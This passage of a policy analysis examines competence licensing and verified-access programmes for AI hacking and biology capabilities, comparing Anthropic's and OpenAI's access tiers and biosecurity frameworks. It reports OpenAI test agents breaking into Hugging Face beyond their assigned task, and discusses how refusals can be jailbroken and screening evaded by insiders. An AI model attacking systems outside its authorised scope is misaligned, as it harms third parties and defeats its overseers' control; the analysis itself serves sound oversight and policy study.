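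A register also works mainly by making punishment likely. That may deter someone who wants to poison a relative and keep the inheritance. It would do less to deter a criminal in a country that won't extradite them, or someone willing to die in an attack. And identifying the person who started an epidemic doesn't undo it.

A register would in one respect work better for AI than it did for poison, because the supplier of a hosted model can watch what the buyer does and cut off access, whereas a chemist knew only what the buyer said at the counter. This makes the record far more useful, but also far more intrusive for honest users. The burden of getting a licence also seems a weaker objection, since a user would qualify once instead of needing a certificate for every purchase.

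### What would show each premise false

Premise 1, that the capability can seriously harm others, is false if the model adds little to what people can already do. LaFollette could point out that parents physically abused or neglected more than half a million American children a year. For AI, the relevant quantity is uplift, which is how much using the model raises a person's chance of completing a task. Researchers can measure it by randomly assigning some people to use the model and others to use only ordinary tools. If the two groups did equally well at a dangerous task, that would count against premise 1 for that task, that model and people of that skill level. The premise could therefore be true for hacking but false for biology.

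Premise 2, that competence would prevent much of the harm, is false if incompetence causes little of it. Most serious incidents might be deliberate acts by skilled people, or mistakes that experts make as often as beginners. Or models might do so much of the work that the user's skill no longer affects the result. An experiment could compare how much damage beginners and experts do when they direct the same AI agent on identical test networks.

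Premise 3, that a reliable test exists, is false if people who pass are no safer than people who fail. Under the AI Act, people who oversee high-risk systems are already expected to understand the systems' limits, avoid trusting them too much and override them when necessary. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) warns that an inspector could check this with a checklist, such as whether the overseer has had adequate training, without finding out whether the oversight works. A better test would have overseers monitor a system for a set time and measure whether they notice bad outputs and correctly override them.

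*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a practical test from the Straits Institute for Applied AI that measures skill in using AI. Candidates do realistic professional tasks with an AI assistant. The testers keep the model version fixed but don't script its answers, so it makes its own mistakes. In one format, software inserts extra errors into the AI's draft, and the candidate has to find them.

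To stop candidates from passing by copying the AI, the testers first run the model alone on each task five times and mark the results. They revise the task unless the model's answers fail or score clearly lower than careful work. Candidates must also reach the pass mark in every area, so producing useful work can't make up for failing to check it. This kind of test is better evidence of competence than a multiple-choice paper. To justify a licence for hacking tools, someone would still have to show that people who pass cause fewer accidents with those tools, and that a result with one model holds for the next.

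Premise 4, that the restriction is enforceable, fails if unlicensed people can cheaply get an equivalent capability from an open-weight model, a foreign supplier or someone else's account. If unrestricted models match restricted ones after six months, a licence can delay access by six months at most. A licence might still influence organisations that nobody is watching if they fear liability, though that fear would not deter an anonymous extortionist. Stanford Law School's *Licensing Powerful and Complex AI* argues that a hospital would avoid using a diagnostic system without a licence because the liability would be too great.

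Premise 5, that the benefits of licensing outweigh its drawbacks, fails if licensing prevents less harm than it causes, for example by leaving competent defenders without tools that attackers have anyway. It also fails if a milder measure would prevent nearly as much harm with far fewer drawbacks. By LaFollette's own standard, evidence that registration and monitoring worked about as well as a competence test would be a reason not to require the test.

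## Verified access to hacking capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI both check users before loosening their models' limits on hacking, but neither requires an exam. People who want help with defence prove who they are and describe their work. Evidence of skill matters mainly for teams that practise attacks, and even then Anthropic usually accepts something else instead. Google's comparable Fairwind Program offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual hacking safeguards, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026).

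In security work, a vulnerability is a flaw that an intruder could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. A penetration test is an attempt to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team does this regularly, playing the attacker against its own organisation or a client. Both companies make their main distinction between this kind of work and defensive work such as analysing hostile software. They revised their rules several times in 2026, and this section describes the rules as of early December.

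### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first offered access by invitation. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, and later its successor Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that secure especially important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the aim was to give members time to find and repair vulnerabilities before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users.

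A head start of this kind doesn't require a skill test or public entry conditions. Anthropic only had to decide whose repairs would protect the most people. But this approach works better in a short emergency than as a permanent rule, because the advantage ends once other models catch up, and until then everyone outside the group depends on what its members choose to repair.

Anthropic then looked for ways to spread the benefits without giving more people the model itself. It publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that blocks dual-use hacking work. In August it started using Mythos 5 to run Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. The customer chooses the code and gets a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, which a person must approve. Anthropic considers direct access to a model the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to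 steer the model, while someone who receives only a repair has much less opportunity to do so.

Products like this make the user's competence less important. The new employee in the hospital's IT department could scan her employer's code without being able to let an AI agent act freely on its network. The protection is weaker for popular software, because everyone's copy has the same flaws. Anthropic describes the product as a tool for scanning code the customer owns.

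Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* that in October Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and reorganised the programme into three tiers.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier now includes recent Mythos models too, and the tiers differ in the work that the safeguards let through. Anthropic sets these conditions:

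| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to intrusions, analysing hostile software, confirming and ranking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration tests, imitating known attackers, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
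| Approved users | No default limit (an individual's approval covers one person) | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | A record as a security team or testing firm | Authority to test such systems, and a list of work that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer because of demand | None |

Applicants use an online portal to register as an individual or a business, verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms, which normally let Anthropic retain their data. An organisation makes one application, through an owner or administrator. An organisation that requests a higher tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of its request. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

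Organisations must also declare that they have certain security controls. Defense Access requires multi-factor authentication and new software keys at least every seven days, with stricter rules from 15 December. Red Team Access also requires company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks on staff, so Anthropic leaves part of the vetting to the employer.

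Approval generally applies to the organisation, and an administrator then chooses which employees get access. But on Anthropic's Team plan, Defense Access switches on for every user, so a small company's accountant could get it along with the head of security. At the higher tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team named in its application, and if it exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose access until it removes the extra users.

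Anthropic forbids users in every tier from using the models for mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which make a system unavailable, often by flooding it with traffic), physical damage, extortion or election interference. It also forbids requests with a stated malicious purpose. The list makes no exception for the owner's consent, so a bank that wanted to test its own website by flooding it with traffic would apparently need another tool. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

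### Where Anthropic asks for skill

Defense Access requires no evidence of skill. For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- **A company's own red team** documents its employer's security programme, for example with the cybersecurity section of an annual report or a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, which an outside auditor issues. It names its leader, gives its approximate size and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also supplies members' certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or a redacted report of an internal test.
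- **A government red team** supplies the same things, except the evidence about its employer's security programme.
- **A testing firm** needs one recognised credential in its own name. It can be an accreditation such as CREST, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident response teams), a recent credit for a discovery in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or authority to issue that catalogue's numbers.
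- **A smaller firm without any of those** must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, and employ at least two testers with offensive security certifications. It also needs a redacted contract or test report, or a client's reference, from the past 12 months.

People earn the certifications Anthropic gives as examples (OSCP, GPEN and CREST Registered Tester) by passing examinations. Only the smaller firm must have them. A company's red team could qualify with a redacted report and no certificates, and a testing firm could qualify through its membership of FIRST, which is not direct evidence of how well its testers work.

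Anthropic probably uses the conference talk, the certificate and the report mainly to check that the applicant is a genuine security team. If it mainly wanted to establish competence, it would be odd to accept a talk in place of an examination. A year-old business, two certificates and a client's reference would take a lot of effort to fake. Anthropic also prefers evidence that it can check in an independent register, and it usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

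Used this way, skill is better evidence that applicants are legitimate than that they will work safely. The only item directly about safe practice is confirmation that someone approves each test in advance, which Anthropic asks for from company and government red teams but not from testing firms. A tester who has an OSCP certificate but habitually skips backups would help his firm's application as much as a careful tester with the same certificate.

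Skill doesn't count for more in the highest tier, Specialized Access, either. Applicants must show that they are authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems or interbank transfer infrastructure, and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic reviews every application in depth with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify, because most operators need help with defence, which the lowest tier already covers.

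### OpenAI's path from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme was meant to reduce how often safeguards blocked legitimate security work. Individuals who verified their identity faced fewer restrictions, and a separate invitation-only programme offered more permissive models. OpenAI still prohibited data theft, creating or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

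In April, OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses less security work and can analyse compiled software without its source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that access should follow "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification. The company wants to replace manual decisions with automated checks over time, and doesn't think it is "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

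Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers when it comes to cybersecurity". Glasswing did roughly that, though for a stated reason and a limited time. But OpenAI also chose who got access first, initially giving GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved defenders fewer refusals on general-purpose models, for work such as reviewing code and responding to intrusions. Red adds models trained specifically for hacking, and covers penetration testing and developing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) said individuals and organisations could get either tier. By late November, individuals could apply only for Blue, though OpenAI acknowledges a few may have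 Red as an exception.

An individual must be at least 18, have a paid plan, protect the account with a physical security key and pass an identity check. An organisation goes through more steps. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes an intake form, a "Know Your Business" check by the identity-verification company Persona, and then an internal review of eligibility and suitability. Access to Red requires separate approval, which the workspace's owner normally requests through an OpenAI account representative.

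After approval, a model's behavior changes only once an administrator enables Daybreak and the user or their software then turns it on for particular work. In OpenAI's Codex app, Daybreak is off by default, so ordinary programming continues under the usual safeguards.

OpenAI's published criteria are less objective than the April principle suggests. OpenAI weighs identity and trust checks, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". Identity checks can be automated, but somebody has to judge how much an applicant would strengthen the ecosystem. OpenAI may also ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, but it doesn't say which certificates or records would be enough. Anthropic, which started with a hand-picked group, now publishes a more specific list of evidence than OpenAI does.

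### What the higher tier unlocks

In August, OpenAI measured how often its models complied with sensitive requests. The test covered advanced work such as bypassing a login, gaining higher privileges on a machine and combining several vulnerabilities into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
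| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

These models would complete about 15 of every 1,000 such requests for a general user, 20 for a Blue user and 950 for a Red user with the newest one. Blue access made little difference because it removed the safeguards that screen requests but left the refusals trained into GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse far less. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied when asked for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts cookies stored by Chrome.

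The percentages measure willingness to complete requests, not whether the answers were correct or the person asking had permission. OpenAI also chose requests of the kind that Red is meant for, so the figures provide little evidence of how much Blue helps with routine defence, such as working out what a piece of malware does.

The two models differed much less in ability. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known vulnerabilities into working exploits, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities. Sol also did best on a harder exploit-writing test under the test's standard limit of 300 turns. So in August, Red mainly gave users permission to use abilities that the general model largely had already. Keeping those abilities from everyone else depended on the general model's refusals withstanding jailbreaks.

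Blue's advantage also depends on the model. As of 30 November, Blue users got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models. On GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI gives them the same safeguards as everyone else and reserves reduced refusals for Red. OpenAI gives some Blue users early access to the slightly older GPT-6 Astra for defensive work, and Riley reports that the company is offering this to more organisations and individual researchers. A defender who has passed the identity check may still have to choose between a newer model and one that refuses fewer requests.

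### GPT-6 Cyber and the job of staying in bounds

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. The testers worked for OpenAI, which built the models, so a rule restricting such systems to competent people would probably have allowed them access, whatever mistakes they made.

OpenAI responded partly by changing the model. GPT-6 Cyber, released on 5 November, is a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to attack only the targets that a researcher has authorised. According to Riley, OpenAI tested this by giving the model a difficult assignment, surrounding it with other services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counting any attack on those services as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added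 the instructions, it observed no violations.

With this training, the model takes some of the precautions a careful user would. If a beginner gives GPT-6 Cyber a correct list of targets, the agent is less likely to enter a neighbouring system. But someone still has to write the list, and if she includes a fragile machine by mistake, a model that follows her instructions perfectly will test it.

According to Shao, OpenAI's researchers used the model to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. OpenAI rates the model "Critical," the highest hacking category in its risk framework. GPT-6 Astra has the same rating but is available to general users with standard safeguards, so the rating alone doesn't determine who gets access to a model.

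To use GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation in Daybreak Red needs further approval and, by default, has to send its requests from approved networks. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) also reports additional identity and account-security requirements, more frequent checks when someone requests high-risk work, and extra monitoring for rule-breaking by the model itself. OpenAI first gave access to a small group of customers and planned to extend it to all of Daybreak Red within weeks, so the separate approval may not last long.

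### Three applicants

Suppose a woman works alone and lives on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who find flaws in their software. Anthropic would consider her for Defense Access and might answer in two days. If approved, she could use Mythos to find a flaw and confirm that it is real, but not to develop exploits. Red Team Access permits exploit development but is closed to individuals, however good their record. OpenAI could approve her for Daybreak Blue once she had a security key and passed the identity check. She couldn't apply for Red, so she would face standard safeguards on the GPT-6.2 models.

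She might be able to get a higher level of access from Anthropic by forming a company. A testing firm can support its application with a single recent credit in the CVE catalogue, as long as the credit is in the firm's name. If she reported her next discovery under the company's name and met the security requirements, the company might qualify for Red Team Access with her as its only tester, although Anthropic doesn't promise to approve every applicant who fits a description. She could therefore gain access without becoming any more skilled.

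A testing firm might have two partners, three years of trading and satisfied clients, but no accreditation or CVE credit. It can apply to Anthropic as a smaller testing firm if both partners hold a certificate such as OSCP, but not if only one does, even if the other is the better tester. In this case Anthropic does require an examination, and it requires it of the applicants with the least other evidence that they are genuine.

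Approval would initially cover only work on the firm's own systems. To test clients' systems, the partners would need separate approval for a managed service, in which they run the model and give the client only results they have reviewed. Anthropic aims to decide on that in about a week, so the whole process would take at least three weeks even if it meets its targets. Meanwhile, a competitor with approval could be using Mythos for the same clients.

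With OpenAI, the partners could apply for Blue themselves, but for Red they would normally have to contact an account representative, and such a small customer may not have one. The rules on client work are also awkward, because OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own with explicit authorisation, yet limits Daybreak to internal use and bars extending it to outside customers. The firm would probably be safest in OpenAI's partner programme, where, according to OpenAI, trained partner staff operate the tools and customers receive the results, though OpenAI decides which applicants are a good fit.

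A bank's red team of thirty people would get access most easily. It could send Anthropic the cybersecurity section of the bank's annual report, the name of the team's leader, confirmation that someone approves each test, and a redacted report of an earlier test. None of the thirty would need a certificate. If the team also tested the infrastructure for transfers between banks, it could apply for Specialized Access, but only 25 people could have it. The bank could also seek Daybreak Red and then GPT-6 Cyber from OpenAI, and it might fit the separate Red group that OpenAI is creating for defenders of critical infrastructure.

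The bank therefore gets the most access, the firm less and the bug hunter the least, even though the bug hunter could easily be the most skilled of the three and the bank the least.

### What each developer relies on

Anthropic relies mainly on organisations to verify access. An organisation has a registration, a reputation and managers who can discipline staff, and Anthropic can check much of this against outside records. Anthropic then limits how many people can use the more dangerous tools and on which devices. This fits its view that direct access is the riskiest kind.

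These checks would do little to stop the skilled criminal from the earlier example, who works for a real security firm. His certificate could even help the firm qualify. Anthropic depends on its classifiers, its monitoring and his employer's background check to stop him, but the background check would find no convictions.

OpenAI puts more weight on individual accounts, at least in its lower tier. It says it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on approved use and legal attestations. It favours these methods because it wants to admit legitimate defenders large and small, and software can check a passport much faster than staff can assess a person's experience. A skill test would make that aim harder to achieve unless it were also automated. In the higher tier, OpenAI relies on organisations much as Anthropic does.

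Daybreak Blue also addresses a problem that a skill test would make worse. *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio, who says the people defending Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models to respond when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Goller thinks Blue fixes this problem, which is most plausible for defenders who have enrolled in advance.

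Goller also argues that a model's safeguards were never the main means of control. An agent works inside the customer's network, so the customer has to see what it is doing, limit which machines it can reach and contain any damage. OpenAI similarly recommends running security work in an isolated environment, away from live systems and the open internet, and specifying in advance which systems and actions are authorised.

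Whether customers follow this advice depends on their competence, and testing whether they can follow it would be more useful than testing whether they can break into a practice machine. An applicant could demonstrate to the supplier that an agent can't get out of their isolated test environment. Anthropic requires red teams to control outgoing network connections, which is a step in that direction, but applicants only have to declare that they do.

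## Verified access to biological capabilities

When biologists apply for restricted AI capabilities, suppliers mainly want to know whether a recognised institution supports the applicant and the work. They don't require an exam, and they ask for even less evidence of skill than Anthropic asks of a penetration-testing firm. A university laboratory can therefore get access that a more experienced scientist working alone can't.

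The restrictions apply to general language models and to biological AI tools, which learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures to predict or design molecules.

### Why the checks fall on institutions

Software can't reliably tell a dangerous biological design from a harmless one. Feldman and colleagues point out that users can get around keyword filters. A homology search, which compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens, will miss a design that resembles none of them. Scientists have incomplete records of what genes and proteins do, and no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether it would cause disease. Feldman and colleagues therefore want suppliers to consider whether they trust the user, as well as whether the output looks dangerous.

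This is a good argument that checking content isn't enough, but it doesn't show that checking people works better, since intentions are hard to predict too. Feldman and colleagues rely on a comparison with banks, which verify every customer and monitor transactions while still processing huge numbers of payments. The comparison suggests that honest users can tolerate such checks, but it doesn't show how many criminals the checks stop.

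Checking users through their institutions is convenient because institutions already hire, train and supervise scientists, and many have committees that review the safety of biological experiments. Companies that make DNA to order already check which institution a customer belongs to, and Carter and Butchello model their own checks on that practice.

A competence test would add less here than in hacking, because a design on a screen can't injure anyone by accident. Accidents happen in laboratories, which have their own safety training and supervision. Most of the harm people fear from the software is deliberate, and skill makes an attacker more dangerous. The main exception is a model that controls laboratory robots. Carter and Butchello think such systems may need extra oversight to prevent both accidental and deliberate misuse. A competence test would make more sense for these systems.

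### Matching the checks to the tool

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, published in January 2026, starts with the tool. Its developer first considers how far someone could misuse it to design a more harmful pathogen or toxin. Three features then raise the risk: new laboratory data in training or testing, the ability to produce designs unlike anything known, and predictions that hold across many kinds of organism. The resulting risk level determines who may use the tool:

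| Risk level | Example | Hosted access | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | A general model of many organisms' sequences, not validated in a laboratory | Anyone | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one virus that is widely used in gene therapy | Identifiable users with a legitimate affiliation | The same, plus a reason for access |
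| 4: high | Learned from high-risk pathogens' genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, plus a reason for access | The same, plus a specific project that needs the tool |

A supplier could confirm a user's affiliation by checking an institutional email address or membership of a relevant group. If users also need a reason for access, the supplier could call them or check a government ID, then look for publications or conference talks. To verify a specific project, it could ask for grant documents and contact someone else at the institution who knows the plans.

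Of the items on this list, publications are the closest to evidence of skill. But Carter and Butchello use them to show that a user belongs to the scientific community, so a student with one paper might pass the same check as a professor with a hundred.

The framework also requires suppliers to balance security with equitable access. Hosting the tool helps with both, because the supplier can watch for misuse and scientists without powerful computers or programming skills can still use it. Carter and Butchello count the reduced need for expertise as a benefit of hosting. A competence requirement would increase the expertise users need.

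Several experts interviewed for the framework wanted flexible criteria, particularly for scientists in the Global South, because the usual evidence of legitimacy favours established institutions. One wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess what applicants submit. At some levels, a supplier may accept a "reasonable explanation" when the usual evidence is missing. This exception helps honest outsiders, but dishonest applicants with a plausible story can also use it.

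Human review also costs money. Carter and Butchello warn that developers with few resources or high staff turnover could struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. They recommend shared platforms that would host many tools and check users consistently. One interviewee said some scientists might still stay away because they fear that revealing their research interests could lead to funding cuts or intimidation.

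### Watching approved users

*Know Your Scientist* sets out a framework with three tiers, the first of which is vouching by an institution. The company hosting a tool decides which institutions to trust, based on signs such as a biosafety committee or a good compliance record, and sets a higher standard for more dangerous models. American rules on dangerous pathogens divide the work similarly, in that the government checks individuals while institutions control daily access.

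In the second tier, the host screens designs as the model produces them. If one resembles part of a pathogen and the user's stated purpose doesn't explain it, the host can freeze the design and have someone review it. In the third tier, the host tracks each user over time and adds up weaker signals, such as repeated flags or work that doesn't fit the declared project. A person has to review the case before the host suspends anyone.

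The screening relies on the same imperfect methods that Feldman and colleagues criticise. They are less of a problem here because a flag leads to a question instead of an automatic refusal, so a false alarm delays a legitimate project but needn't end it. The screening could still miss a new kind of dangerous design, and the host would then have to spot something odd in the user's wider behaviour.

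Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of users and institutions that have lost access for misuse, so that a banned user can't move to another supplier. This would make bans a much stronger deterrent but mistaken bans much worse. Feldman and colleagues leave the appeals process to each host.

Hosts could adopt all this voluntarily, without new laws. Feldman and colleagues suggest that the federal government might eventually also vet individual researchers for access to the riskiest models, though they consider this the hardest option to carry out.

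### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer

OpenAI has put much of the institutional approach into practice. It offers organisations two kinds of trusted access, one for using its general models in biological work and one for using GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life sciences research. It has also added special routes to GPT-Rosalind for academic laboratories and biodefence projects.

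| Route | Who can apply | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | General models for approved biological work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Specialised models, in two tiers |
| Rosalind Academic Plan | Laboratories at American universities | Sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, without the API |
| Rosalind Biodefense Program | Research teams and organisations with a defensive project, from any country | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API |

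OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for access to the general models. Applicants must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. They also need a biological research purpose that fits the institution's mission. Approved uses include developing vaccines, analysing genomes and teaching under an institution's supervision.

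Much of the form concerns the danger from an organisation's own staff. It asks the organisation to confirm that it has channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The organisation must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and it generally has to cover third-party claims arising from use that violates the terms. None of these conditions tests the scientists' competence.

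GPT-Rosalind began with a narrower group. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced it in April for qualified Enterprise customers in the United States and named the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among the organisations OpenAI was working with. Applicants needed legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse, and a secure environment limited to approved users. Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that OpenAI opened the preview to eligible organisations worldwide in June. OpenAI ended the preview in September.

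OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes the two tiers in which the models are now offered, Discovery and Research. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which OpenAI has given to a limited set of organisations. Discovery users get an older model with stricter monitoring, and they need a further review to move to Research. OpenAI decides which tier an organisation qualifies for, but its guidance doesn't list the evidence needed to qualify for Research.

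Approval is narrow. A laboratory's approval doesn't cover everyone with an email address from its university, and an approved organisation can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outside customers. So a company that wanted to sell a simpler interface to small laboratories would have to use another model.

OpenAI's *Bringing GPT‑Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced the academic plan in October. The head of the laboratory, or someone designated to lead it, applies on behalf of the group. Universities outside the United States can't use this plan but can seek access under an Enterprise or Business agreement.

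The biodefence route, announced in May, comes closest to assessing competence. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks for proposals that are "technically credible" and includes questions about the team's readiness, biosecurity and access controls. These questions assess a team and its project, not each person who will use the model. They also help OpenAI decide whom to subsidise, as a grant application would.

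OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* lists early partners including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software that screens DNA orders, and CEPI, a coalition trying to develop vaccines against epidemics faster. OpenAI also extended access to selected American and allied government bodies.

Anthropic and Google have products for scientists too. Anthropic's Team plan for scientists, launched in August, offers free standard seats and $15-a-month premium seats for up to 10,000 lead researchers at nonprofit institutions, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 024*. Scientists in industry aren't eligible. Google, which restricts access to AlphaFold 3's weights by affiliation, released Co-Scientist, a research product, also in August.

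Anthropic's plan makes access cheaper but does not necessarily make the model less restrictive. A virologist with a free seat will still face the refusals of harmless questions that Marshall and colleagues found, unless Anthropic also loosens the safeguards for her.

### Material that even verified scientists may not get

Marshall and colleagues propose a rule for the content of answers as well as the identity of users. They divide the questions in *BioTIER* into three sets:

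- **Refuse to everyone:** 249 questions concern a narrow range of knowledge that could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers should also remove this material from training data. Only researchers testing whether the removal worked should get an exception.
- **Answer for verified scientists:** 149 questions concern research with both medical value and serious potential for misuse. Users would need institutional oversight.
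- **Answer for anyone:** 144 questions concern harmless biology, including general or well-known facts about dangerous subjects.

A separate label marks questions about pathogens on official control lists, so a developer could withhold answers to those questions even from verified scientists. Another label estimates the technical skill of the person who would ask each question. The access recommendation doesn't use this estimate, so a beginner and an expert with the same institutional approval would get the same answers.

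Refusing something to everyone requires safeguards that work, and the tests found a large gap in them. On one topic in the highest-risk set, even the four strictest models answered as many as 83% of the questions when they should have refused. Most of the 52 models answered every question on that topic, which Marshall and colleagues leave unnamed for safety.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five *Biosecurity Data Levels*, which would apply restrictions earlier, to the data developers use to build models. Level 0 contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers general patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect, and level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility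 in viruses likely to infect people. Level 4 covers changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms.

There is some evidence that withholding training data limits what a model can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out certain data on viruses, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved. Someone who obtains the withheld data can therefore undo the restriction, at least partly.

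Bloomfield and colleagues therefore focus on new data that isn't yet generally available. They base their higher levels on the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are especially important for building dangerous models. They acknowledge that some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread, and that they would have to revise the levels if sequences proved to be enough.

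Scientists would use the most sensitive data inside a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. OpenSAFELY in England handles health records this way. If a scientist trains a model on highly hazardous data, the environment should also prevent the model's weights from leaving. Such environments have not been proven to work for very large training runs, which may need special computing clusters.

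Bloomfield and colleagues include training, proof of identity and a contract among the conditions for access. The training condition is closer to a competence requirement than anything OpenAI asks of ordinary GPT-Rosalind users. It would also affect fewer people, because it applies to those who build models with sensitive data, not to everyone who later uses the models. If access to that data were controlled, developers could worry less about publishing some models openly. During a serious outbreak, governments would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible.

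### A scientist without an institution

Suppose a virologist has retired after thirty years and now writes free software to help health agencies track new variants. She has many publications but no employer, grant or laboratory.

She would have a reasonable chance of getting access under Carter and Butchello's framework. She could use hosted tools up to level 3 if a supplier accepted her membership of a scientific society as an affiliation. Her publications and a sensible explanation might get her hosted access at level 4 too. She would find it much harder to obtain the weights of a level 4 tool, because nobody could supply project documents or confirm her plans.

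OpenAI's programmes are less flexible. She couldn't apply for either main programme as an individual, and she doesn't run a laboratory at an American university. The biodefence programme covers her subject, but she would probably have to join or form a team.

Feldman and colleagues think people outside institutions who aren't doing cutting-edge research have little reason to use tools that could design pandemic pathogens. They compare this with the rule that people shouldn't work unsupervised with live ones. Their argument that biological designs need laboratory testing is fairly convincing for someone designing proteins, but not for someone writing software to track variants. OpenAI lists early detection and epidemiological modelling among the biodefence work it wants to support.

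Her best option under their framework is sponsorship by a university. But the university would gain little from overseeing her, and any misuse would damage its standing with suppliers. Feldman and colleagues regard an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. However, an institution might refuse only because its lawyers are cautious, or because a virologist has moved to a town where nobody knows her.

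Defenders of the institutional approach can also reply that she loses access to relatively few tools. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the two highest risk levels than at the lower ones, and the framework leaves hosted tools at the lower levels open to everyone. This reply is stronger if she doesn't need the few tools she loses.

A competence exam would probably be easier for her than finding a sponsor, and she would pass it. But it would only confirm the skill her publications already show, and there would still be no colleague or manager who might notice if she misused the tool.

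### An insider with a genuine project

Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company secretly wants to cause harm. He has a job, publications, an approved project and a manager who will vouch for him. He would pass every entry check in Carter and Butchello's framework, and a skill exam as well.

Monitoring would be less effective against him than against most users because his real work requires designs that resemble parts of viruses. A reviewer who compared a flagged design with his stated purpose might well let him continue. Feldman and colleagues concede that slow, careful misuse is hard to detect, that no access control fully solves the problem of insiders, and that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution. They claim only that vouching and monitoring deter people acting alone and make misuse harder.

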